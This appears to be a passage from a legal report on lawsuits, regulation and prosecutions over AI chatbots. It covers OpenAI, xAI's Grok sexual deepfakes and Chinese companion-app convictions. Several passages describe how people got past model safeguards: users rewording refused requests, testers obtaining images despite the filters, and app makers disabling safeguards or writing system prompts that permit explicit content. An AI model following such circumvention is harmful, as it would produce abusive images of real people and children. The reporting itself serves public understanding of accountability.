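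State consumer-protection laws generally let an attorney general ask for an injunction and a penalty for each violation. The maximum is $10,000 for a wilful violation in Arizona and $40,000 in Iowa, so the same sentence in an advertisement could cost OpenAI far more in one state than in another. Nine judges could also issue nine different orders about how ChatGPT must behave. No procedure can join cases from different states' courts, but if OpenAI got them all into federal court, a judicial panel could send them to one judge for pre-trial work, as happened with the Clearview class actions.

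### Federal efforts to block state AI laws

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The department's intervention against Colorado's AI Act was part of the same campaign.

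Unless Congress acts, the federal government has to persuade judges to strike down state laws one at a time, and it has targeted laws written specifically for AI. Florida's suit relies on a 1973 consumer statute and older tort rules, which apply to other products as much as to chatbots. Even the ban that the House passed made an exception for general laws that treat AI like other products. The federal campaign therefore has little effect on the nine suits.

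Congress could still pass a broader law, but that would be politically awkward because eight of the nine attorneys general belong to the president's party. OpenAI has better federal arguments in older law, such as the First Amendment. It could also argue that a state order that changed ChatGPT for everyone would unconstitutionally regulate the rest of the country.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

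In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people and injured dozens more in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. The suspect had discussed scenarios involving gun violence with ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned the account months earlier, but the suspect opened another one. According to NPR, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the posts and that employees had considered alerting the police, but the company decided not to.

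Here, people at OpenAI had seen the conversations and found them alarming, knowledge that seems to be missing in the Florida case. That still doesn't make the company an accomplice, because banning the user suggests it didn't want the crime to succeed. The more natural question is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

English-speaking legal systems generally impose no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot company is not a therapist, and the threat may not identify a victim. In 2006 Canada's Supreme Court held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a woman whom a drunk guest injured on the drive home. The family of a critically wounded Tumbler Ridge victim is suing OpenAI,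 and will have to argue that the company was closer to the danger than those hosts were. The best evidence for this is that OpenAI reviewed the account and decided to ban it.

A broad duty to report would also produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 500 million users are planning a killing, and that a filter catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. The police would receive about 50,000 names, and fewer than one in 500 would belong to a real attacker. This is a good argument against automatically reporting every flagged conversation, but a much weaker one against reporting when employees have already read the messages and become worried, as they reportedly had in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI has since promised to strengthen its procedure for referring accounts to the police.

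### Days from the shooting

The days run from 17 April 2025. The eight October suits are not in the table because they don't arise from the shooting alone.

| Route and target | First binding step | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution, Ikner | Murder charges, 2025 | Open; trial due in June 2027, after day 770 |
| Criminal investigation, OpenAI | Subpoena, day 369 | Open in September 2026; no public charge |
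| Civil suit, widow | None known | Open; filed on day 388 |
| State civil suit, Florida | None known | Open; filed on day 410 |

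## Sexual images made with Grok: the same harm before courts, regulators and prosecutors

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, posted many of its altered photographs publicly on his social network X, so his companies could not claim for long that they were unaware of them. By contrast, no evidence made public so far shows that anyone at OpenAI knew what the Florida gunman was asking ChatGPT. Grok's images led to an urgent court order in Amsterdam, investigations in London, Dublin and Brussels, a criminal inquiry in Paris, and lawsuits on both sides of the Atlantic. The Amsterdam order took 87 days. By early December 2026, none of the investigations was known to have ended.

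### The editing feature and the estimates

Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the network. A user could type an instruction under a stranger's photograph, such as to put the woman in a bikini, and Grok's account would reply with the altered picture. According to the Amsterdam District Court's judgment (2026), X also offered an "Edit image with Grok" option that led to the Grok app or website, where another button posted the result back to X. Neither method involved asking the person in the photograph for permission. Day counts below start from 29 December.

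The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group. It estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images to X in the 11 days to 8 January, of which 23,338 appeared to depict children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted and scaled up the result. The figure for children therefore rests on about 100 sampled images, and chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

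The New York Times used AI models to sort Grok's images and had staff check a selection. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. This is lower than the Center's estimate partly because the Center also counted images of men and children.

Neither figure is a count of illegal images, because the Center treated swimwear as sexualised and did not establish who had consented. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which goes further than the estimate, because some sexualised pictures of children fall short of the legal definition. But both counts leave out images that people made in the separate Grok app and never posted on X.

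### Thirty-five days to an injunction

*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch charity that works against online sexual abuse, decided that regulators were moving too slowly. On 4 February it wrote to xAI and X demanding that they stop. It got no reply, and on 19 February it asked the Amsterdam court for a *kort geding*. In this Dutch procedure a single judge hears both sides, usually in one sitting and without witnesses, and can issue a provisional order that takes effect at once. The court held the hearing on 12 March and issued the order on 26 March, 35 days after the request (case ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2026:3106).

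The three defendants were xAI, the American company X Corp, and X's Irish company, which runs the network in Europe. The judge ordered them to pay Offlimits €2,226.57 in costs. Dutch courts usually award lawyers' fees on a fixed scale well below what the lawyers charge, so a charity that loses this kind of case is not at risk of being ruined financially. A Dutch fund for crime victims also backed Offlimits.

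Dutch law allows a foundation to sue on behalf of people with similar interests if its statutes cover those interests and it safeguards them adequately. The judge applied the lighter requirements for foundations that seek no damages, and Offlimits did not have to name any supporters. This matters because a victim who sues over sexual images in her own name draws attention to them. Offlimits could also act over sexual images of invented children, which have no victim who could bring a claim.

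xAI and X objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough to negotiate first, as the law requires. The judge, E.A. Messer, was unimpressed, since the companies had ignored the charity's letter for a month and proposed a meeting only after receiving the summons.

### The court's power over American companies

Clearview has resisted European regulators for years by arguing that the GDPR does not apply to it. xAI and X could hardly argue this, because their own privacy policies named xAI and X's Irish company as the controllers of Dutch residents' data, meaning the companies that decide how and why to use it. The GDPR lets people sue a controller in the country where they live. A picture of a recognisable person is personal data even when the body in it is fake, so digitally undressing someone without consent broke the regulation.

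This reasoning does not work for a picture of a child who does not exist. For those images the judge relied on general Dutch tort law, under which conduct can be unlawful because it offends unwritten standards of decency. Relying on tort law gave the court less reach. The judge would not rule on X Corp's distribution of images of fictional people outside the Netherlands, so X Corp's ban covers only the undressing of people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) announced that it had won all its claims, which overlooks this restriction.

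Jahangir links the ruling to *Russmedia*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2025 that an online marketplace was jointly responsible for personal data in a user's advertisement. Judge Messer did not cite that case and did not need it, because the companies had already described themselves as controllers.

### Screenshots against assurances

Both sides agreed that Grok should not produce such images and disagreed only on whether it still could. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that it did. They described filters added on 4 January to protect children, and limits on images of real people that were in force worldwide by 20 January.

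On 9 March Offlimits tested the claim. It uploaded a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him slowly undressing, and Grok made it without checking for consent. Offlimits also obtained a sexualised picture of a fictional girl who, it said, looked about 14. The judge left open whether that picture was illegal but took it as a sign that users could get past the limits. According to the judgment, the companies sent their denial on the day of the test. The letter containing the quoted words was in fact three days older, but the test still contradicted it.

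The companies weakened their own case. They argued that making abuse images of children was impossible, but also that nobody could guarantee full compliance. They said Grok had refused the charity's prompts when they repeated them, but they had tried this only in the version built into X. They had not tested prompts that gave a child's age, because the law forbids such tests. A developer that may not test its safeguards in the obvious way deserves some sympathy, but it still cannot claim to know that they work.

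The companies could fairly complain that they received the charity's examples only on 11 March, the day before the hearing. One video also shows only that the safeguards could fail, not that they often did. But that was enough for an order against the company that had built them, because Offlimits only had to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards, whereas in a criminal trial reasonable doubt protects the defendant. The judge added that if Grok could no longer make the images, as the companies claimed, they would not have to pay any penalty.

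xAI also argued that the user makes the picture and Grok is only a tool. The judge replied that a court may order a company to prevent unlawful images without deciding whether it is liable for them, and that xAI was the right party to address because it controls what Grok can do. That made the case quicker to win. It also means that the ruling does not settle whether a victim can claim damages from xAI.

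### The penalty and its limits

Each defendant owes €100,000 for every day it breaks its part of the order, up to €10 million. The judge set this cap separately for each company, so the total could reach €30 million, although Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, and most news reports mention a single cap of €10 million. Under Dutch law the money goes to the claimant, who has to show the breach and collect within six months. One test that shows a breach could therefore be worth €100,000 to Offlimits. Each company's penalty stops growing after 100 days of breach, and €10 million is a small sum for a company owned by SpaceX, Musk's rocket business.

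The undressing ban legally protects only people resident in the Netherlands. Offlimits says it applies worldwide because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives, and in practice xAI would have to apply it that way. Offlimits could collect money much more easily from X's Irish company than from xAI in California, because EU countries enforce one another's judgments. In California, it would face the same obstacle as the regulators that fined Clearview.

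The companies had four weeks to appeal, until 23 April. No appeal or payment had become public by early December. An appeal can greatly weaken an urgent order. In October 2025 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom won an urgent order against Meta over its Facebook and Instagram feeds. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal temporarily suspended the order on 28 October (Court of Appeal of Amsterdam, 2025) and did not decide the appeal until 133 days later (Gerechtshof Amsterdam, 2026).

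### Victims who sue for money

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January, day 17, over sexual images that X users had made of her with Grok, the magazine Complex reported. xAI responded with a suit in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service obliged her to bring her claim there. xAI cannot use that argument against people who never opened an X account and whose photographs somebody else uploaded.

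*Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that three teenagers in Tennessee filed a proposed class action on 16 March, and that in November several more plaintiffs alleged that Grok had made naked images from photographs of them as children. Some claimants accuse xAI of having trained Grok on images of child abuse. If proven, this would be a complaint about xAI's own conduct before any user typed a prompt. A class action over the editing feature has a practical weakness, because many of the people depicted do not know the pictures exist.

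In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato criticised Grok in January, and users responded by making pictures of her in a bikini and a video in which someone drugs her with chloroform before a sexual assault. She announced a High Court claim against xAI on 3 June, day 156. The Jerusalem Post's *Labour MP Jess Asato sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok deepfake images* lists the grounds of the claim as breach of data protection law and misuse of private information. The second ground may cover an invented scene, because England's Court of Appeal held in 2006 that information can be private whether it is true or false.

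Asato wants damages, an acknowledgement that xAI acted illegally, and an order for it to stop. By late July she was asking for permanent safeguards in Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). The court has to decide whether a developer is liable for a picture that somebody else requested, which the Amsterdam judge could leave open. She argues that Grok's ability to make such pictures was a design choice. She also takes a bigger financial risk than Offlimits did, because an English court normally makes the loser pay most of the winner's actual costs.

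### Consumer law in Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon

The first American officials to act sent letters. In mid-January California's attorney general told xAI to stop and to report its measures within five days, citing state laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). On 23 January, 35 attorneys general jointly demanded changes. The North Carolina Department of Justice's list of signatories includes Virginia and Oregon. These letters are not binding unless a court orders the same measures.

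Baltimore sued xAI under the city's consumer protection law in the last week of March. Virginia and Oregon did not sue until November, ten months after signing the joint letter. Virginia sued SpaceX, X and xAI on 23 November, day 329, accusing them of misleading millions of Virginians about Grok's safeguards and seeking up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, 2026). Oregon filed a separate suit. Virginia had warned the companies in October (Free Press Journal, *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies*, 2026).

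As in Florida's case against OpenAI, the deception claim depends on the companies' own statements. Their January announcements that they had dealt with the problem could become evidence against them if the safeguards failed as often as journalists and charities found.

### The part of Grok that Ofcom could not investigate

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, day 14, under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act makes social networks assess the risk of illegal content, limit users' exposure to it and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in extreme cases ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

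The investigation concerns X's Irish company. Ofcom also considered investigating xAI over the separate Grok app but found that it mostly lacked the power to do so. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act covers services on which users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search the web and cannot make pornography falls outside the Act. The Act requires age checks for chatbots that can make pornography, which keep children from seeing the pictures but do not protect the people shown in them.

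If a man asks Grok on X to undress a colleague in a photograph and the result appears under her post, X has duties under the Act. If he makes the same picture in the Grok app and keeps it on his phone, the Act does not require xAI to prevent it. Since 6 February he commits a crime in either case, because a new British offence covers creating such an image or asking for one. Parliament created this offence before it gave anyone the power to regulate the software.

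On 14 October, day 289, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It had discovered that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X had fixed the fault at once. Ofcom then set aside the duties about children without making findings (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026)). Ofcom said the fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok that had prompted the case. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok that day.

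Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding by then. If it issues one, X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

### Data protection regulators and the European Commission

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, can investigate both the making and the publication of Grok's images, because data protection law applies to both. On 3 February, day 36, it opened an investigation into whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards. Clearview's dispute with the ICO about foreign companies matters less here, since X and xAI openly serve British users.

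Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its own case in February. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads, so the Dutch regulator would usually have to leave a case against X's Irish company to the Irish regulator. Dutch courts don't have this restriction, which is one reason a charity could get a court order while the regulators were still collecting documents.

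On 8 January the European Commission told X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and on 26 January, day 28, it opened a case under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

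On this evidence the case looks unusually easy. The Commission does not have to trace victims, only to show that X should have assessed a feature built into its own network. X can argue only that Grok was a separate service. The delay is easier to blame on procedure and politics than on difficulty of proof, since the US government is pressing Europe to enforce the Act less. An earlier case against X under the same Act took two years and led to a €120 million fine in December 2025 over matters such as misleading blue ticks. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028.

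### Countries that blocked Grok

Governments in South-East Asia moved much faster. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January (day 12), and Malaysia did so the next day. The Philippines followed within the week and lifted its ban after what its technology department called "corrective actions", according to a headline republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, with conditions.

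A ministry that can order a website blocked needs little proof and no cooperation from the company. Blocking is also crude, because it cuts off the whole chatbot for everyone in the country, including people who were using it for homework. In Britain, Ofcom would first have to persuade a court, and it warned that it would seldom try because of the effect on free expression. None of the three countries that blocked Grok is known to have made xAI pay anything, and once access was restored they had no order in force like the one from Amsterdam.

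### The criminal investigation in Paris

The Paris prosecutor began investigating X in 2025 over suspected manipulation of its algorithms. After the January images, the inquiry grew to include complicity in distributing child pornography and the creation of sexual deepfakes. Police searched X's French offices on 3 February. Prosecutors summoned Musk to answer questions on 20 April, but he did not appear.

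On 7 May, day 129, the prosecutor's office announced that it had opened a judicial investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Investigating judges, who must look for evidence both for and against the suspects, now run the inquiry and will decide whether anyone should stand trial. Prosecutors asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. This status requires serious or consistent evidence and gives suspects access to the file, but it is not a finding of guilt. If suspects do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

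Complicity in French law requires knowing help, so the prosecutors face the same problem as Florida does with OpenAI, though they have more evidence. The images were public, and Musk was following the trend. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that he played along with it and promoted it. *Le Monde* reported in March that prosecutors suspected him of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. But joking about bikini pictures does not necessarily show that he intended child abuse images to spread, and the judges would need evidence about those images in particular. Musk called the investigation politically motivated in July 2025, before it covered Grok's images.

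A warrant would matter mainly if Musk travelled, because American courts are unlikely to extradite him for running a social network. French police arrested Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging app Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024, and judges placed him under formal investigation four days later over crimes committed on his app.

### xAI sues a user

On 14 July, day 197, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina, in a federal court in Texas. South Carolina had already charged him with sexual exploitation of minors. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) describes a complaint in which xAI accuses him of using false identities and turning ordinary photographs into explicit ones. xAI says that Grok refused him several times and that he breached its terms of service by rewording his requests to get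 around the refusals.

xAI is probably not suing for the money, since a man facing a long prison sentence may well be unable to pay damages. The suit does let xAI present the user as the wrongdoer and itself as another victim. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI faces other suits in which plaintiffs argue the opposite. Prosecutors have already won convictions against individuals who made such images, so holding users responsible is not new. But a user's guilt does not clear the company, because a court can hold both responsible.

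The dates in the complaint could also hurt xAI. PCWPlus' *Beperelte egyik felhasználóját az xAI a Grokkal készített deepfake-ek miatt* reports that Harwood allegedly used two accounts for this purpose between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026. That period began three weeks before the editing feature appeared on X and ended four weeks after the safeguards of 20 January. A plaintiff's lawyer will ask whether any of his attempts succeeded after 20 January. If any did, xAI's own court filing contradicts the assurance that its lawyers gave Offlimits on 6 March.

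### The European ban on nudification tools

On the day of the Amsterdam ruling, the European Parliament voted by 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on AI services that undress people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026). The ban became part of the AI Act and took effect in the first week of December 2026. The Act's highest fines, for prohibited uses of AI, are €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

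Products that exist only to undress people in images are simple to ban, but Grok is a general tool that can be made to do it. Parliament's version therefore exempted systems with effective safety measures. That exemption raises the question argued in Amsterdam of how many times a safeguard can fail and still count as effective. A regulator that has to prove a safeguard ineffective will need to run far more tests than Offlimits, which produced only a handful of images.

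Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs another rule when it has not enforced the ones it has. She is right about the platform X, which the Digital Services Act already covers. Her argument is weaker for the separate Grok app, because that Act, like Britain's, mainly covers spreading content, not making it. The new ban applies directly to the developer, but it does not cover the images from January 2026 or give the people in them a right to compensation.

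American states will find it harder to write such a ban because the Constitution protects speech. Minnesota passed the first one, and xAI challenged it. In early September a federal judge left the law in force while the case continued, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026), but xAI later won a ruling that stops the state from enforcing the law against the company.

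### What changed in Grok, and when

Nearly every change the companies announced came in the first 22 days, before any court or regulator had ruled against them.

| Day | Legal or official step | Change in the product |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | India orders X to review Grok | Stronger filters against sexualised images of children |
| 7 to 11 | Ofcom contacts X; Commission orders it to keep documents | Image generation through Grok's account on X limited to paying users |
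| 12 to 16 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens its investigation | Grok's account on X stops editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 17 to 22 | St. Clair sues; California demands a halt | Limits on images of real people applied worldwide |
| 28 to 36 | Commission and ICO open cases; police search X's Paris offices | None announced |
| 87 | Amsterdam injunction | None made public |
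| 289 | Ofcom announces the narrowed investigation | Gap in X's age checks already closed |

On 2 January, India's IT ministry ordered X to review Grok and report within 72 hours. The filters for children came two days later, but public anger was growing at the same time, so the effect of the order cannot be separated from that of public pressure. The changes were also less complete than announced. On 16 January, *The Guardian* could still make videos of real women stripping to bikinis, and in early February Reuters got sexualised images even after telling Grok that the subjects had not consented. Offlimits reported in March that a free Grok account was enough to produce such material.

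xAI had to tell Offlimits in writing how it was complying with the injunction, within ten working days of receiving it, Jahangir reported. Its answer is not public. By September Grok was under tighter control, according to PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*, but investigations by *The New York Times* and a Canadian child-protection centre were still finding abuse material posted by users on X.

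### Days from launch to outcome

| Route | First binding step | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Website blocks, Indonesia and Malaysia | Block, days 12 and 13 | Access restored, days 34 and 25 |
| Regulator action, European Commission | Order to keep documents, day 10 | Open |
| Regulator action, Ofcom | Demands for information, by day 25 | Open; narrowed on day 289 |
| Regulator action, ICO | None known | Open since day 36 |
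| Civil suit by an association, Offlimits | Injunction, day 87 | The same injunction; no appeal known |
| Civil suit, Asato | None known | Open; announced on day 156 |
| Statutory civil suits, Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon | None known | Open |
| Criminal investigation, Paris | Search of X's offices, day 36 | Open; no charge known |
| xAI's suit against its user | None known | Open; filed on day 197 |

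## Criminal convictions for sexual material made with AI: app makers and users

No prosecutor is known to have charged anyone at X or xAI over sexual images made with Grok. But on 3 December 2026, a Shanghai court upheld prison sentences for the two makers of a far smaller chatbot app, over sexual text its users had asked for. Courts in Britain, the United States and Australia have mostly convicted users.

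### Alien Chat

Alien Chat offered conversation with AI characters and promised young people intimacy and emotional support. Its makers, known in most Chinese reports by the pseudonyms Wang and Li, connected the app to large language models from abroad rather than training their own, and released it in app stores in June 2023. When users reported it to the authorities in April 2024, it had more than 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 paying ones, and had collected over 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees, according to *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026). Police arrested both makers that month and the service stopped.

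In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced two app makers, one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months, for producing obscene material for profit, a crime that requires no identifiable victim.

Police drew a random sample of 150 paying users to measure how much of the app's output was obscene. *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), a report in the Nanjing newspaper 扬子晚报, gives the results. Police classed 3,618 of the 12,495 chat segments as obscene (29%), and 141 of the 150 users had at least one. For a sample of that size, this implies a true share of between about 89% and 97% of paying users. The estimate does not cover the 92,000 users who never paid. Police did not class the other 71% of segments as obscene, which is consistent with the makers' claim that they were selling companionship and that sex was one of the things people talked about.

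### The prompt as evidence of intent

The strongest evidence was the system prompt, a standing instruction that an app's maker attaches to every conversation and that users normally don't see. According to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026), the court found phrases in it such as "explicit sexual content is allowed". The court concluded that the model would not have kept producing obscene text if the makers had not repeatedly changed the prompt, and that they did so to help sexual conversations run smoothly, not to improve performance. The makers had also checked the character descriptions but not the conversations.

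Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, said the changes were meant to make the characters livelier and more emotional. But he also quoted a line of the prompt telling the model that "explicit sexual content are expected", according to South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). That line suggests the changes were also meant to elicit sexual content.

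Zhou's better argument was that foreign models of the time readily produced sexual replies, so the prompt may have mattered less than the court thought. He asked for an experiment to test whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornography. That test would favour the defence too much, because a model's output varies and hardly any prompt makes a result certain. Sending the same user messages with and without the disputed lines, and comparing how often the replies were obscene, would be more useful.

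Florida's prosecutors have had to look for someone at OpenAI who made a decision, while the Shanghai prosecutors had the instruction and the two people who ran the app.

### Who produced the text?

The defence also argued that the users, not the makers, had produced the obscene text by steering the conversations. The chats were private, and Zhou asked how they had harmed anyone. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, said that developers at most help users generate pornography, and questioned punishing developers when nobody had charged the users. A person can normally be an accomplice only if someone else has committed a crime.

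The trial court avoided this difficulty by treating the app's makers as the producers. It relied on China's 2023 interim rules for generative AI, which hold service providers responsible as producers of the content their services generate. This is the weakest step in the court's reasoning, because a rule about what a company must supervise does not determine who "produced" something under criminal law. Zhou argued that officials should have first tried a warning or an order to fix the app.

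The authorities had trouble deciding which crime the makers had committed, according to 刘 (2026) in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. Police opened the case as illegal use of information networks but detained Wang for producing obscene material. Prosecutors later indicted the makers for disseminating it. The trial court accepted that private chats did not amount to dissemination and convicted them of producing the material instead.

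On appeal, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned its first hearing in January 2026 to consider whether experts should explain the technology. It held a second hearing in May and gave its final judgment in December, convicting both makers of producing and disseminating obscene material and leaving their sentences unchanged. Adding dissemination is hard to reconcile with the trial court's view of the chats, and press reports that day gave no reason for it.

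### Six makers in Yuyao

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, answered the argument about users better. *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), in China's main legal newspaper, 法治日报, describes the case of a former programmer at a large games company, surnamed Zheng, and five partners. They disabled a model's safeguards and in January 2025 launched a service that sold sexual chat and pictures. It generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones, but took in only about $24,000. Police arrested all six in September 2025.

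The court accepted that users chose the characters and typed the instructions, but found that they did so within a framework the defendants had built and that the defendants kept substantial control over what the model produced. On this reasoning, makers are responsible because of what they did to the model. A company whose user defeats working safeguards, as xAI alleges of the man it sued in Texas, would have a much stronger defence than Zheng, who removed the safeguards himself.

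The six received sentences of between three years and one month and three years and ten months, plus fines, and none appealed. They could have received at least ten years, the minimum for an especially serious case, which a 2004 judicial interpretation sets at 5,000 obscene pictures. Examiners found more than 9,000 in a random sample of 12,500 still images alone. The presiding judge, Zhu Zhanglin, told the newspaper that courts should discount totals inflated by AI's bulk production of pictures, and should treat private use differently from public distribution.

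Chinese courts also convict users who sell what they generate. A man in Hubei province was sentenced to ten months and fined 5,000 yuan for selling AI-written erotic novels, Kocpc reported. Regulators reached many more people than prosecutors did. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a July 2026 rule made ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdraw their companion apps, without anyone having to classify individual chats first.

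### A British sentence

In October 2024 Bolton Crown Court sentenced Hugh Nelson, 27, to 18 years in prison, about 16 months after police arrested him. Nelson, who pleaded guilty, had used 3D design software with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, and had sold some of them to order.

The court needed no new law because England has treated a "pseudo-photograph" (an image that looks like a photograph, however it was made) like a real photograph since 1994. Making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Nelson's sentence was longer partly because he had also encouraged other people to rape children.

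### The first American convictions

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with threats and with real and AI-made nude images. He also posted AI-made obscene material using the faces of local boys. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. The last is an offence under the Take It Down Act of 2025, and prosecutors believe he is the first person convicted under that law, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio).

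On 8 September 2026, about 15 months after his federal arrest, a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years. Local police had already charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025 and again in April, but each time he was released and carried on, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026).

The Act can account for only a small part of that sentence. Its maximum prison term is three years, and it could cover only what he published in the few weeks between 19 May 2025, when it became law, and his arrest. The obscenity charge alone carries up to 20 years.

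Other American prosecutors have also relied on the older laws. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Iowa (2026) announced a 15-year sentence for a 20-year-old who had made sexual images of real girls with AI. He was convicted of receiving child pornography and of 11 counts of cyberstalking. Another Ohio man got 14 years for altering pictures of children he had access to and for distributing abuse images that involved no AI (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*).

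These long terms mostly reflect threats, real child victims or other abuse images, so they are a poor guide to the likely sentence for one fake picture. The first person sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake laws had made and distributed explicit AI images of a teenage girl. He avoided jail after the judge found no malicious motive, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026).

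Strahler had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. No charges against any of their makers are known. Strahler was easy to find because he telephoned his victims. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported that experts warn such prosecutions are getting harder.

### The Take It Down Act

The Act makes it a federal crime to use an online service to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which are software-made or software-altered images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. It therefore does not cover an obvious cartoon.

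For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person depicted had not willingly exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher either intended harm or caused it. For a forgery of a minor, they must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to sexually arouse someone. Publishing a forgery carries up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish one carries up to 18 months and 30 months respectively. Hoodline (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service counts seven separate publication and threat offences.

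Unlike Britain's new offence, the Act does not punish making a forgery without sharing it. It also does not punish supplying the software. To charge a developer, an American prosecutor would have to show that the developer knowingly published the image, or rely on accomplice liability, which requires intent.

The second half of the Act applies to platforms, meaning websites and apps that mainly host users' posts. They had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal procedure. A victim or their representative can send a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that it was published without consent, and gives contact details. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

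The FTC enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Victims cannot sue a platform under the Act for ignoring their requests. Because platforms risk a penalty for leaving up an unlawful picture but are protected if they remove a lawful one in good faith, a cautious company will remove nearly everything that people report. Free-speech groups therefore fear that people will use false requests to censor others.

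The removal duty has much the same gap as Britain's Online Safety Act, because it probably does not cover a picture that a user makes in the separate Grok app and keeps. Foreign sites are a further difficulty. Strahler had posted on Motherless, a site based in the Netherlands, and Dutch authorities took the site offline in May 2026 after a CNN investigation.

### When the law reaches the maker

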